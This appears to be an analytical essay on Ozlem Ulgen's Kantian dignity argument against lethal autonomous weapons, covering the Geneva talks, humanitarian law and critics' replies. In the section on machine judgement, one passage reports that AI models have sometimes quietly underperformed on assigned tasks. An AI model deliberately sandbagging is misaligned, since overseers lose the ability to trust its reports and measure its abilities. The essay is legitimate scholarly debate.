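# Ozlem Ulgen on human dignity, autonomous weapons and legal responsibility for AI

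## Ulgen's career, the weapons debate and the ideas she takes from Kant

Ozlem Ulgen is a scholar of international law and ethics who writes about autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence. She argues that killing by machine violates human dignity, that the law of war depends on human judgement, and that a human must always answer for what an AI system does. She takes much of the philosophical basis for these claims from Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German thinker, and set out her reading of him in *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2017).

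When that article appeared, she was a senior lecturer in law at Birmingham City University and a visiting fellow at Wolfson College and the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law, both at the University of Cambridge. By 2019 she was Reader in International Law and Ethics at Birmingham City. The University of Nottingham, where she took her doctorate, now lists her as Associate Professor in Law. She has also taught international law at Sheffield and Aberdeen, and is a non-practising barrister.

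Much of her work has been drafting rules for others to adopt. She contributed to UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which 193 countries adopted in November 2021, and to two technical standards that the engineering association IEEE published the same year. She has also taken part in the UN talks on autonomous weapons for several years. Nottingham, her employer, calls her work there "instrumental" in influencing the experts who produced a set of guiding principles in 2019. That claim is hard to check, because states agreed the principles collectively after hearing from many people.

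### What a lethal autonomous weapon is

States have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS), according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an explainer from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The closest thing to one is in the *Rolling text* (2025), the running draft of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, which discusses these weapons in Geneva. The draft describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts as a LAWS if a human sets the parameters of the target in advance.

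A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until an operator on the ground or its own sensors find a target, and then attacks it. If a soldier launches one with the setting "any tank of this type, inside this valley, for the next two hours", the soldier has chosen a class of target, a place and a time, but not the particular tank. If the sensors pick out the tank and the munition attacks without anyone's approval, it is a LAWS. According to a UN transcript, the group's chair confirmed this reading in 2026, saying that a weapon that itself determines which objects to strike within a category falls under the description. He distinguished that case from one where the personnel have identified a particular formation themselves.

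A remotely piloted drone may look much like an autonomous weapon from the ground, but its crew, who may sit thousands of miles away, watch through its cameras and decide on each strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in an advocacy paper (ICRC (2026)) that users of an autonomous weapon will likely not know who or what it will hit, or when and where.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) records that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with a human supervising. The ICRC worries that militaries are loosening those limits.

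Ulgen's description differs a little from the GGE's. In *Technological Innovations and the Changing Character of Warfare*, a paper for the seventieth anniversary of the 1949 Geneva Conventions, she characterises LAWS by their use of AI and robotics to gain "varying degrees of autonomy" in acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. She includes systems that remove humans from the decision to use lethal force only "to some extent". Her description is therefore broader than the GGE's on human involvement but narrower on technology, because a weapon can be autonomous without any AI. UNODA gives the example of a landmine, which operates by itself once someone has armed it. A reader could agree with Ulgen about a learning system that searches for people without agreeing with her about every weapon that fires by itself.

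### How the Geneva talks work

The GGE works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons through separate protocols, of which there are five so far. The treaty's 128 member states held informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up the GGE, which has met since 2017. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group is open to member states, states outside the treaty, international organisations and non-governmental organisations.

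Only the member states decide, though, and they do so by consensus, which in practice gives each a veto. Academics and campaigners can speak and file papers. Ulgen filed two in 2018, one on how to define and regulate LAWS and the other on the responsibility of commanders. The UNODA page for the 2026 sessions lists working papers from Egypt and Türkiye alongside ones from the Red Cross and the Human Flag Association.

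Consensus has produced some results, including the 2019 guiding principles. The group's chair told a UN preparatory committee that on 4 September 2026 the group had adopted a report on three years of work. Before that, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty, while asking for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

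The treaty's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026 is the best illustration of the veto. Nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to a news report that the Swiss law professor Andreas Ziegler reposted (Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), but the conference did not agree to do so. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. At around two in the morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions. By half past three, the draft had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer included prohibitions.

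The experts will report back in 2028 on an instrument that may or may not be binding. Switzerland's foreign ministry welcomed the mandate as a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating at once. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia also kept observers, including the European Union, out of the conference. An outside expert such as Ulgen therefore depends on the states' goodwill even to attend. Any influence she has comes from supplying arguments and wording that a government then takes up.

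### The rules already in force

Whatever happens in Geneva, autonomous weapons already fall under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules recur throughout Ulgen's work, and all three are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty.

- Distinction: the parties to a conflict must always tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
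- Proportionality: nobody may launch an attack if the civilian death, injury and damage they expect from it would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and to choose means and methods that spare civilians.

A general rule, the Martens Clause, supplements these specific ones. In 1899 the delegates to a peace conference at The Hague could not agree on the status of civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. Fyodor Martens, a lawyer in the Russian delegation, proposed a declaration to cover whatever the delegates had left unsettled, and it went into the preamble of that year's Hague Convention on land warfare. States repeated it in 1907 and later wrote it into the first article of Additional Protocol I. It now provides that, where no treaty covers a case,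 international law still protects civilians and combatants through principles drawn from established custom, "the principles of humanity" and the demands of public conscience. The GGE on LAWS included the clause, with small changes, in its draft.

Lawyers have long disagreed about the clause's legal force. Some treat it as a source of obligations, others as a reminder that conduct isn't permitted just because it isn't banned. Ulgen takes a strong view, calling it a fundamental principle of customary international law that expresses human dignity. The clause doesn't contain the word "dignity", so her link between the two is an interpretation. In support, she lists many legal texts that do mention dignity, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the German and South African constitutions. These show that dignity has wide legal standing, but she needs Kant's philosophy to argue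 that "the principles of humanity" in a treaty on warfare mean dignity as he understood it.

### Kant as Ulgen reads him

Kant wanted to know what makes a moral rule binding on everyone, including people who would rather not follow it. Many rules, such as "study if you want to pass the exam", bind only people with a certain aim, and Kant called these hypothetical imperatives. A categorical imperative binds people whatever they want. His main formula for finding one is to act only on a rule that you could at the same time will as a law for everybody.

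Ulgen illustrates the test with Kant's own example of the false promise, in which someone makes a promise with no intention of keeping it. If everyone did this, people would learn that promises are worthless and stop relying on them. A false promise works only if other people believe it, so the liar cannot will that everyone do the same, and the rule fails the test.

Ulgen gives two explanations of why a rule allowing lying promises fails. In a footnote she gives Kant's reason, that the rule would necessarily destroy itself once everyone adopted it. In her main text she emphasizes the damage, saying that people would lose trust in one another and find it hard to enter into contracts. She likewise argues that ownership would be insecure if stealing were right. She also requires a universal rule to be "fundamentally beneficial to humankind". A strict Kantian would object to this requirement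 because it depends on consequences, and elsewhere in the article Ulgen recommends Kantian ethics precisely because its rules hold regardless of their consequences. The objection doesn't affect her conclusion about lying promises, which are wrong on either explanation, but it would matter for a rule whose benefits people dispute.

She also responds to the more familiar complaint that the test lets anyone turn a private conviction into a universal law. She argues that the person proposing a rule is not its only judge, and that other people's reasoning counts for as much as the proposer's. She takes two requirements from modern Kantians. The reasons for a rule must be "public and shareable", in Christine Korsgaard's phrase, and, as Onora O'Neill requires, other people must be able to follow the rule in thought and use it to guide their actions.

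The test identifies moral rules without explaining why anyone would care to obey them. Here Kant brings in autonomy of the will, which he defines as the will's property of "being a law to itself". A person who keeps a promise only for fear of being sued is responding to pressure from outside. A person who keeps it after seeing that the rule holds for everyone is obeying a law of their own making. This is not a licence to do as one pleases, because the only laws a will can give itself in this sense are ones that could hold for all. Nor does it require people to have no desires. On Ulgen's reading, personal motives may enter into the deliberation, and are permissible if the person can reconcile them with a universal rule. Kant imagines a community of people who make such laws together and live under them, the "kingdom of ends", and Ulgen locates a person's self-worth partly in belonging to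 it as both author and subject of the rules. (Kant's autonomy has little in common with the autonomy of an autonomous weapon, which means only that the machine operates without an operator.)

A being capable of all this is a rational being. Ulgen lists four characteristics of such a being: it can understand and reason, make universal moral rules and be subject to them, reason about what to do, and reflect on its options before it acts. She also discusses judgement, which for Kant is the faculty of seeing a particular case as falling under a general rule. Rules cannot fully replace judgement, because someone still has to decide whether a rule covers the case at hand.

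From here Kant reaches his other well-known formula, never to treat humanity, in oneself or in anyone else, simply as a means, but always at the same time as an end. A passenger may use a taxi driver as a means of getting home, because the driver has agreed to the arrangement and can refuse the next fare, but it is wrong to treat someone as nothing more than a means. Ulgen explains this through Kant's distinction between relative and objective ends. A relative end has value because somebody wants it, and something equivalent can replace it, while an objective end has a worth that nothing can replace. People are objective ends, and their special worth is called dignity. Ulgen concludes that dignity limits what anyone may do to a person in pursuit of a relative end, and that this reason for restraint takes precedence over all others.

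Ulgen argues that people who behave irrationally or wickedly still have dignity, because dignity depends on the capacity for rational conduct and not on the conduct itself. If it depended on how well people used their reason, it would rise and fall with their behaviour, some people would have more of it than others, and someone would have to judge how much each person had. Dignity would then be a personal characteristic, whereas the worth of an objective end does not depend on personal characteristics. Murderers who reason badly about what to do could still have reasoned well, which is why we blame them. Ulgen points to passages in *The Metaphysics of Morals* where Kant accepts that wrongdoers have dignity and that others must not mistreat them or hold them in contempt, and she explicitly extends this protection to unlawful combatants and "unjust enemies".

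The reply works well for criminals and enemy soldiers, who plainly have the capacity, but less well for someone who has permanently lost it through injury. Ulgen speaks of "potential rather than actual possession of rationality" and intends this to include deficient rationality. An infant naturally fits that description, but it is hard to say the same of someone in an irreversible coma. Kantians have long argued over such cases, and she doesn't pursue them.

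Dignity also does not make a person immune from force. Ulgen derives from Kant a general duty not to harm others, but she says harm may be necessary in exceptional circumstances, including warfare and self-defence. The law of war can allow a soldier to kill an enemy soldier who has full dignity.

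## Human dignity as a reason against killing by machine

Many legal objections to LAWS depend on how badly the machines perform. If a drone cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, sending it to hunt soldiers among farms is unlawful. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, point out that this kind of objection no longer holds once a machine can tell the two apart. An argument from dignity would still apply to a machine that never made a mistake.

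Ulgen made such an argument in her 2017 article on Kantian ethics. She made it at greater length in *Human Dignity in an Age of Autonomous Weapons* (2020), which began as a 2016 conference paper, and restated it in *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, a book chapter she wrote during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Killing for a relative end

The 2017 version takes up little more than a page. Set out as steps, it runs like this:

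1. A person is an objective end, with a worth that nothing can replace.
2. An army that uses a LAWS to kill someone does so in the hope of preventing harm to others, and that hope is a relative end.
3. A relative end is not enough to override a person's dignity.
4. So the army wrongs the person it kills.

The argument is no different if step 2 refers to rifles instead of LAWS. Soldiers with rifles also kill in the hope of preventing harm to others, so if the argument works, their killing is wrong too. Ulgen can't want that conclusion, because she accepts that harm may be necessary in war.

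Step 2 is also doubtful in itself. The people an army hopes to protect are objective ends too, and a commander who kills a machine-gunner to save a village is hardly acting on a passing desire. Ulgen could answer that the death is certain while the benefit is only hoped for. She also says that such killing may be reckless if nobody has considered the alternatives and consequences, but that is a good reason for care with any weapon.

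Ulgen expects utilitarians to reply that one death may be justified if it prevents several. She admits that the law requires commanders to reason in this way when they weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage. She objects that counting lives treats the people sacrificed as mere objects. But the proportionality rule also governs bomber crews and gunners, so her objection applies to much of lawful warfare.

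The machine's importance is clearer in an exception Ulgen makes for autonomous systems that can track and identify a human target but cannot kill. Suppose a drone finds a sniper on a roof and sends his position to a soldier, who shoots him. The sniper would have died for the same relative end if the drone had fired. If the soldier's shot can be acceptable and the drone's cannot, the difference has to lie in the human decision to kill. The argument needs that premise, but the four steps don't include it.

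She comes closest to supplying it when she complains about a "hierarchy of human dignity". When a machine replaces a soldier, she argues, the soldier's dignity is "not only preserved but elevated above the human target". Commanders, programmers, engineers and remote pilots escape the reasoning that ought to precede killing someone, and they don't witness the consequences. Taken literally, the phrase conflicts with her account of dignity, in which everybody has it equally and nobody can lose it. She is better read as saying that the army behaves as though its own people were worth more.

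### Status and respectful treatment

In the longer paper, Ulgen divides the argument into two strands. The first treats dignity as a status that carries rights and duties, and she says autonomous weapons deny the equality of persons and diminish the duty not to harm others. The second treats dignity as respectful treatment, which she thinks people do not receive when they face machines instead of human combatants.

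Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, summarises how the 2016 version develops this. On this account, the weapons undermine equality because the side that has them removes its own soldiers from physical danger while exposing its targets to more. As stated, this is a weak argument. Two people can have equal moral status and face very unequal risks, and armies have always tried to make risks unequal with armour, trenches and longer-range guns. The inequality would also disappear if both sides had the weapons, but Ulgen presumably wouldn't think that this restored respect for persons.

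The duty not to harm is more promising, if the claim is that people kill more readily when killing is safe and distant. In the later chapter, Ulgen says that remote pilots show moral disengagement, with less fear of dying and less inhibition about killing. Her sources are an article in an ethics journal, a newspaper piece by someone who worked on the US drone programme, a magazine feature and a book. These are weak support for a general claim about how distance affects people. Her evidence is also about pilots, so it would have to be extended to commanders who launch a machine and never see the target.

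Ulgen's central claim about respectful treatment is that the weapons treat people as disposable objects. The chapter describes a target whom "a faceless and emotionless machine" removes as if he had no interests. Human Rights Watch similarly charges that the algorithms reduce people to data points. According to Sharkey, Ulgen also argues that the weapons can add to their targets' suffering and humiliation, citing certain Hellfire missiles that burn and incinerate bodies. She also points to the stress that a constant threat of attack causes among civilians.

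The Hellfire example has little to do with autonomy. Remotely piloted drones carry the missile, and it burns people in the same way whether a person or a machine chose the target. Concern about suffering can even favour the machines, since *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* raises the possibility that precise weapons which kill at once would violate dignity less than older ones that left soldiers to die slowly. Of the arguments in this strand, only the charge that a machine treats people as objects would still apply to such precise weapons, because it does not depend on how much people suffer.

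### From dignity to law

The phrase "elementary considerations of humanity" in the paper's subtitle comes from the International Court of Justice. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. The treaty on naval mines applied only in wartime, but in 1949 the Court held that Albania should have warned the ships, and it based this duty partly on "elementary considerations of humanity". This precedent helps Ulgen because the Court used a broad principle to find a binding obligation where no treaty rule applied.

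The Court used the phrase "elementary considerations of humanity" again in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. Ulgen cites that judgment for its treatment of Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires humane treatment of people who are not, or no longer, taking part in the fighting. The Court said the article's rules reflected these considerations and were a minimum for every armed conflict. Ulgen reads human dignity into the phrase, and in her abstract she presents the Court's case law as a modern development of Kant's ideas.

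Ulgen argues that two articles of Additional Protocol I extend the duty of humane treatment to enemy combatants. Article 75 requires humane treatment "in all circumstances", and Article 1(2) contains the Martens Clause. She says that using autonomous weapons to kill supposed wrongdoers bypasses these obligations, and she compares it to what Kant called "disgraceful punishments", such as having a man torn apart by dogs.

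Article 75 is too narrow to support this argument. It protects people who are in the power of a party to the conflict, such as prisoners. An armed enemy sentry at his post is not in the attacker's power, and Common Article 3 doesn't cover him either while he is fighting. The comparison with punishment doesn't fit him, since soldiers do not shoot a sentry to punish him. Ulgen therefore has to rely on the Martens Clause alone for most of the people an autonomous weapon would attack.

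Whether the clause amounts to a ban depends on its legal force, which is disputed. Even if it is only a tool of interpretation, one of the expert views Human Rights Watch lists, it could affect the reviews that states must carry out before using new weapons. A government lawyer could invoke "the principles of humanity" when deciding how strictly to read the existing rules.

The Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons is discouraging for anyone who wants more than that. The judges invoked elementary considerations of humanity and the Martens Clause, but still held by eleven votes to three that neither treaty nor custom contained a comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons as such. It is hard to see how those principles already outlaw a drone that attacks one soldier if they did not outlaw a weapon that can destroy a city.

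Ulgen's writing fits the more modest view. In 2017 she described an "emerging" belief among some states that the law should forbid LAWS in advance, and she presented the Geneva talks as a way to develop rules that might regulate or ban them. Neither remark would make much sense if dignity already made these weapons unlawful. In the later chapter she calls dignity a guiding principle for interpreting and applying rights. Her legal materials give states a reason to negotiate a ban and help them interpret existing law, but they don't establish that a ban exists.

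### Four ways to kill a sentry

Suppose an enemy sentry is guarding an ammunition depot at night. He is a lawful target, no civilians are near, and he dies instantly. He could die in any of four ways:

- A rifleman shoots him from two hundred metres away.
- A drone pilot on another continent watches him on a screen and fires a missile.
- An artillery crew twenty kilometres away shells the depot, without knowing that he is there.
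- An autonomous drone, under orders to attack armed people around the depot for the next hour, detects him and attacks.

| Ulgen's complaint | Rifleman | Drone pilot | Artillery | Autonomous drone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He dies for a relative end | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| His killers are safe from him | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| His killers do not face him | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
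| No human decides to kill him in particular | No | No | Yes | Yes |

No row in the table applies only to the autonomous drone. The complaints about safety and face-to-face killing also apply to remote pilots and gunners. The drone pilot may do better than the gunners on witnessing the consequences, because a pilot can watch the sentry for hours beforehand and see the body afterwards.

Ulgen would accept part of this result. In the published abstract she applies the argument to semi-autonomous weapons, such as remotely piloted drones, as well as fully autonomous ones, so pointing out that it condemns drones does not refute her. But she is inconsistent about them. In the 2017 article she says that combining human action with remotely controlled weapons "keeps the human at the centre of decision-making", which sounds like approval. A few pages later, she includes remote pilots among those she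 describes as immune from ethical decision-making.

The artillery shell is the hardest case for Ulgen. Armies have used long-range guns for more than a century, and treating every shell as an affront to dignity would undermine most of the law of war. She acknowledges the general problem in her abstract, where she observes that technology has long distanced soldiers from the battlefield and asks what makes autonomous weapons different.

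One possible answer is that it is wrong to select a human being for death without any human judgement about that person. The gunners decided to destroy a place, and the sentry was in it, but nobody, human or machine, singled him out. The autonomous drone singles him out by matching him against a description, and no person considers whether he in particular should die. He may have put down his rifle a moment earlier, or be trying to surrender. On this account, the killing by the autonomous drone is wrong in a way that killing by the rifleman or the pilot is not, and killing by the gunners probably is not either. The account also explains the exception for machines that only track and identify. But the hierarchy of dignity and the loss of face-to-face killing, which Ulgen emphasizes, play almost no part in it.

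### The critics and the best replies to them

Sharkey and the Croatian lawyer Petra Perišić cite Ulgen. The other critics discussed here criticize dignity arguments in general, mostly those of the philosopher Peter Asaro and of Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Their objections apply to Ulgen's argument only where it shares a premise with the arguments they criticize.

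Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, calls the dignity objection "almost bizarre" in his book *Army of None* (2018). He says no legal, ethical or historical tradition gives enemies "the right to die a dignified death in war". He overstates the legal point, since states have long banned poison, expanding bullets and orders to take no prisoners. But those rules limit suffering or protect people who surrender, and none entitles a soldier to have a human decide whether to kill him.

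Anthony Pfaff, a retired US Army colonel, gives the Kantian reply in The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*. He says the objection is about respect, not about death by robot being more horrible. He draws on the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who holds that respect requires anyone who harms another person to know that they are harming a person, and to act for reasons that take that person into account. A machine can't do this. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow concludes that the case for calling such weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban.

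Pfaff ultimately opposes a ban. He argues that if a more precise weapon sometimes helps people and never leaves them worse off, using it counts as acting for their sake, even if a machine makes every decision. That may be true of civilians, but the sentry is worse off facing a weapon that doesn't miss.

In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), an ICRC blog post written in her personal capacity, the philosopher and Swiss diplomat Ariadna Pop questions what is special about autonomous weapons. If dignity rests on our ability to make our own choices, every weapon violates it, because every weapon can end that ability. If dignity is instead a high rank in the order of beings, any lower being that kills a human violates it, including a virus.

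Neither half of Pop's objection quite fits Ulgen. Pop warns that Kant meant more by autonomy than the freedom to choose, but then tests the argument using the simpler meaning. The part of Ulgen's argument about status concerns the rights and duties that people have towards one another. Unlike a virus, the officer who launches an autonomous drone has such duties, and on a Kantian view it is the officer who wrongs the target. But Pop's demand for an explanation still stands, and the four killings show that Ulgen's stated reasons don't fully meet it.

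Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, makes the same demand more formally. He argues that the claim that a machine kills disrespectfully begs the question unless someone names a capacity that respectful killing requires and that humans have but machines lack. He considers emotion, but replies that soldiers in the heat of battle often can't feel the gravity of what they do, and that emotion can mislead them, as with an American helicopter gunner in Iraq who mistook a journalist's camera for a gun in 2007. He adds that machines might one day have emotions too, and thinks that much the same replies work against an appeal to human intention.

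The capacity to reason about moral rules and be bound by them gives Ulgen a better basis for her argument than emotion does. She requires only that the soldier have this capacity, not that he use it well, which somewhat weakens Lim's point about the heat of battle. Still, the person he shoots gains little from a capacity for respect that the soldier doesn't use. If a machine really had this capacity for moral reasoning, Ulgen's objection to letting it kill would weaken. But by her own Kantian standard the machine would be a rational being, and an army could no longer treat it as mere equipment.

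The most direct challenge comes from Kahn (2022), who argues in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* that dignity can require the use of these weapons. He imagines an officer in a just war who must capture a position. The only soldiers available will probably attack civilians, while an advanced autonomous weapon would reliably avoid doing so. Kahn grants for the sake of argument that killing enemy soldiers by machine expresses contempt for them. He counts this as a violation of "non-basic" dignity, and the failure to protect civilians as a violation of "basic" dignity, which takes priority. He thinks that even if the soldiers are well behaved, the officer must use the machine if it is better at sparing civilians, unless there is a countervailing reason.

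Kahn admits to stating the priority "rather dogmatically", and a Kantian would reject it. If dignity has no equivalent, nobody may treat soldiers as objects to secure more of it for civilians. Ulgen could also say that the officer should call off the attack. But in one version of Kahn's case, capturing the position is the only way to stop large-scale atrocities against civilians. Refusing to use the machine would then mean abandoning people who have exactly the same dignity as the soldiers. Ulgen's 2017 argument contains no answer to this beyond its general refusal to count lives, and I expect most readers to find that refusal hardest to accept in this case.

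Sharkey agrees with Ulgen that autonomous weapons offend against dignity, but does not think this sets them apart from other weapons. Chemical and nuclear weapons also cause extreme suffering, and she notes that a Kantian could condemn any weapon that does so. People also disagree about what dignity means, so Sharkey recommends using it alongside other arguments. She is more convinced by the argument that the machines cannot recognise civilians. Ulgen does say which meaning she intends, and she could add that offending against dignity is still wrong when other weapons do it too. That is a fair defence of her moral claim, but it does not explain why a treaty should ban only one class of weapon.

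Perišić (2025), in *Killed by Robot or Human*, uses Ulgen's 2016 paper mainly as support, citing it on the intrinsic worth of persons, the charge that algorithms treat people as objects, and the inequality between a side that has machines and one that does not. She answers the objection that a dead soldier is dead whatever killed him by arguing that the law protects a dignified death as well as a dignified life. But she doubts that dignity can be the main justification for a complete ban, because its meaning is so diffuse and the weapons might reduce casualties. She proposes instead that a person must always have the final say over a target, even if a machine selected it.

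Ulgen's exception for machines that track and identify targets suggests much the same rule. Using such a machine would meet the dignity objection only if the person approving the attack had the time and information to think about the target. An operator who presses "approve" every few seconds doesn't think about the sentry, so the objection to the drone attack applies here too.

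## Machine judgement and what counts as human control

The dignity argument seems to require a person to think about the target before an attack, so Ulgen needs to explain why a machine can't do that thinking. In her 2017 article she answers that machines are not moral agents. In her 2019 article on the Geneva Conventions she turns to how much thinking the people around the machine have to do.

### Human will and machine will

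For Kant, a moral agent makes rules that it could will for everyone and obeys them. Ulgen says this requires a sense of freedom, dignity and self-worth, which a machine does not have. A weapon that learns from earlier engagements may develop settled ways of choosing, and she is willing to call the result a "machine will". But the machine adopts these ways of choosing without judging that they hold for everyone. Drones in a swarm might even develop rules for staying out of each other's way. Ulgen regards this as functional coordination between machines, which has no bearing on how they ought to treat people.

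She also distinguishes technologies by who makes their rules. Humans design fully autonomous technology, but it then generates its own rules from its data and experience. With human-machine technology, people create the rules or keep adjusting them. Her example of a rule that people can impose comes from the German government's 2017 guidelines for self-driving cars, which require the car to accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to a person. This rule meets the Kantian demand for reasons that are public and shareable because anyone can read it and argue with it, which is much harder to do with a rule that a weapon generates for itself.

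Ulgen concludes that a weapon making its own rules "would not comply" with IHL. That conclusion is too hasty because the rules a machine learns could still be lawful, though uncertainty about what it will learn is a good reason not to rely on it. She also compares the machine's will to Kant's hypothetical imperatives, "without any constraints", which does not fit a system whose makers choose its training data, test it and limit what it may do. Many learning systems fall between her two categories. She does not think human involvement solves everything, since communication links fail and hackers can change a system's rules. She wants a backup that can suspend or abort an operation, and she sees good reason to restrict the technology to set tasks in places where people can contain any harm.

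Her distinction between trust and reliability is more useful. Following Onora O'Neill, she says that trust concerns the claims and actions of people, so a commander who "trusts" a drone can only mean that it does its job with acceptably few errors. Suppose the manufacturer reports that the drone misidentified two targets in a thousand trials. That figure measures the drone's reliability, but the commander still has to trust that the manufacturer ran the trials honestly and on terrain like the commander's. Ulgen's supporting remark that machines cannot make claims is outdated, because chatbots now make them routinely, but nobody can hold a chatbot to its claims in the way a commander can hold a manufacturer.

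### Which claims can evidence test?

Ulgen's claims about freedom and self-worth are conceptual. No field trial would show whether a drone understands freedom, and shooting more accurately would not bring it closer to having a will in Kant's sense. The claims can still be doubted on philosophical grounds. Kant meant the moral law for rational beings in general, whereas Ulgen calls setting up moral rules "a purely human endeavour". She also defines rationality as the capacity for rational thought, whether or not it is used, and admits that an AI system's potential for such thought might satisfy that part of the definition. She replies that this would be a low threshold, and that people would need to know much more about what sort of rationality the machine had.

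Ulgen also makes claims about behaviour, saying that machines cannot deliberate, cannot pull back at the last minute, and cannot go against their rules except through malfunction or bad programming. But AI models in 2026 work through alternatives before acting, refuse some instructions, and have sometimes quietly done worse than they could on assigned tasks. A weapon can pull back even without such a model, since an engineer can program a missile to veer off when it loses its target.

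Ulgen could reply that developers trained the refusals into the models and that the quiet underperformance was a malfunction. But if every departure from the rules counts as a malfunction, her claim is true by definition, and a commander can't use it to predict what the machine will do.

None of this makes the models moral agents in Kant's sense or makes them safer to arm. A weapon that sometimes disregarded its orders would alarm a commander more than one that never did, so the evidence against Ulgen's description of machines supports her worry about unpredictability. Whether a machine can disobey matters less for the law of war than whether it judges well in difficult cases. Ulgen accepts that machines can outperform people at repetitive work such as clearing mines, but she doubts that they can appraise a human situation.

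### The claim that machines would kill more ethically

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known case for the other side in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He starts from soldiers' misconduct. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians, and fewer than half agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. A robot feels no fear or anger and has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned attack against the laws of war and blocks any that would break them. He expects such a robot to break the law less often than people do, but not to be perfect.

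The United States made a related argument in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a paper for the GGE's April 2018 session. Some of the benefits it describes have little to do with machines choosing whom to kill, such as munitions that deactivate themselves and software that makes commanders more aware of nearby civilians. Ulgen can accept these, since she wrote in 2019 that technology which supplements human agency without replacing it would not necessarily breach IHL. Her position conflicts with the paper's claim that civilians can also benefit when machines select and engage targets.

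Suppose an enemy soldier climbs out of a trench with one hand in the air and his rifle still in the other. He may be surrendering, or he may be about to shoot. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacking anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", and it isn't clear whether he has. Arkin's argument supports using a robot here, because it can risk waiting for him to drop the rifle, while Ulgen's supports using a human soldier, who can shout at him, notice that the rest of his unit has already surrendered, and work out what he means.

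Ulgen does not mention Arkin in the 2017 article, but she gives two answers that bear on his case. One is her refusal to count lives. This does not answer Arkin's argument, which need not trade one person's life for another's. If the robot really made fewer mistakes about surrender, every man in the trench, including the one with the rifle, would be safer from an unlawful death, so refusing to add up lives is no reason to send whoever makes more mistakes.

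Her other answer is that the law requires discretion and robots have none. She says soldiers need discretion to prevent unnecessary suffering, take precautions and assess proportionality. She cites the legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, who argue that when a weapon's decisions are predetermined, each person's case does not get careful consideration.

This is a much better answer, but it depends on what discretion is. If discretion is a skill, Arkin can propose testing it by showing robots and soldiers thousands of recordings of real and faked surrenders and counting the errors. Surrender would be a hard test for a machine, because frightened people improvise and because an enemy who learned which signal the machine accepted could fake it. In Ukraine, Russian soldiers have surrendered to piloted drones by gesturing at the camera, and the crews have guided them into captivity.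 An autonomous drone would need to recognise the gestures and guide the soldiers without a crew. These are reasons to expect soldiers to do better for now, but they don't show that machines never could.

If discretion instead means that a person must consider this particular man, no test result could satisfy the requirement. But the law doesn't require artillery crews to do this.

Putting a human in charge does not guarantee the judgement Ulgen wants. She criticises American drone operations in Pakistan and Afghanistan whose rules allowed strikes on armed men of military age for "suspicious activity", even when nobody knew who they were. People made those decisions, but they did so by matching behaviour to a pattern, which is close to what Ulgen says a machine does.

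### More than an on/off switch

At the GGE's first session, in November 2017, governments spoke of "meaningful human control", "human judgment", "human involvement" and "human supervision", often interchangeably. Ulgen argues that the type and extent of control matter more than the label. In her view, "a simple human operated on/off switch" that triggers an attack is not adequate control. She argues that people must actually and effectively exercise judgement before and during a weapon's deployment. She calls this the human agency continuum.

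Before deployment, the people exercising judgement include designers, programmers, manufacturers and the legal advisers who review new weapons. During deployment, they are mainly commanders, who choose the weapon, verify the target and weigh the likely harm. Humans must also be able to monitor, supervise and deactivate the weapon. Ulgen bases this standard on several articles of Additional Protocol I.

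| Article | What it requires | Why Ulgen thinks it needs a human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 36 | Determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful | Lawyers, engineers and officials must judge the weapon while they study and develop it |
| 48 | Distinguish civilians from combatants | Someone must understand the situation and interpret people's behaviour |
| 50(1) and 52(3) | In case of doubt, presume that a person or object is civilian | Someone must assess the doubt and use discretion |
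| 51(5)(b) | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive | Someone must weigh that harm against the military advantage beforehand |
| 57 | Verify targets and take feasible precautions | The duty falls on "those who plan or decide" on an attack |
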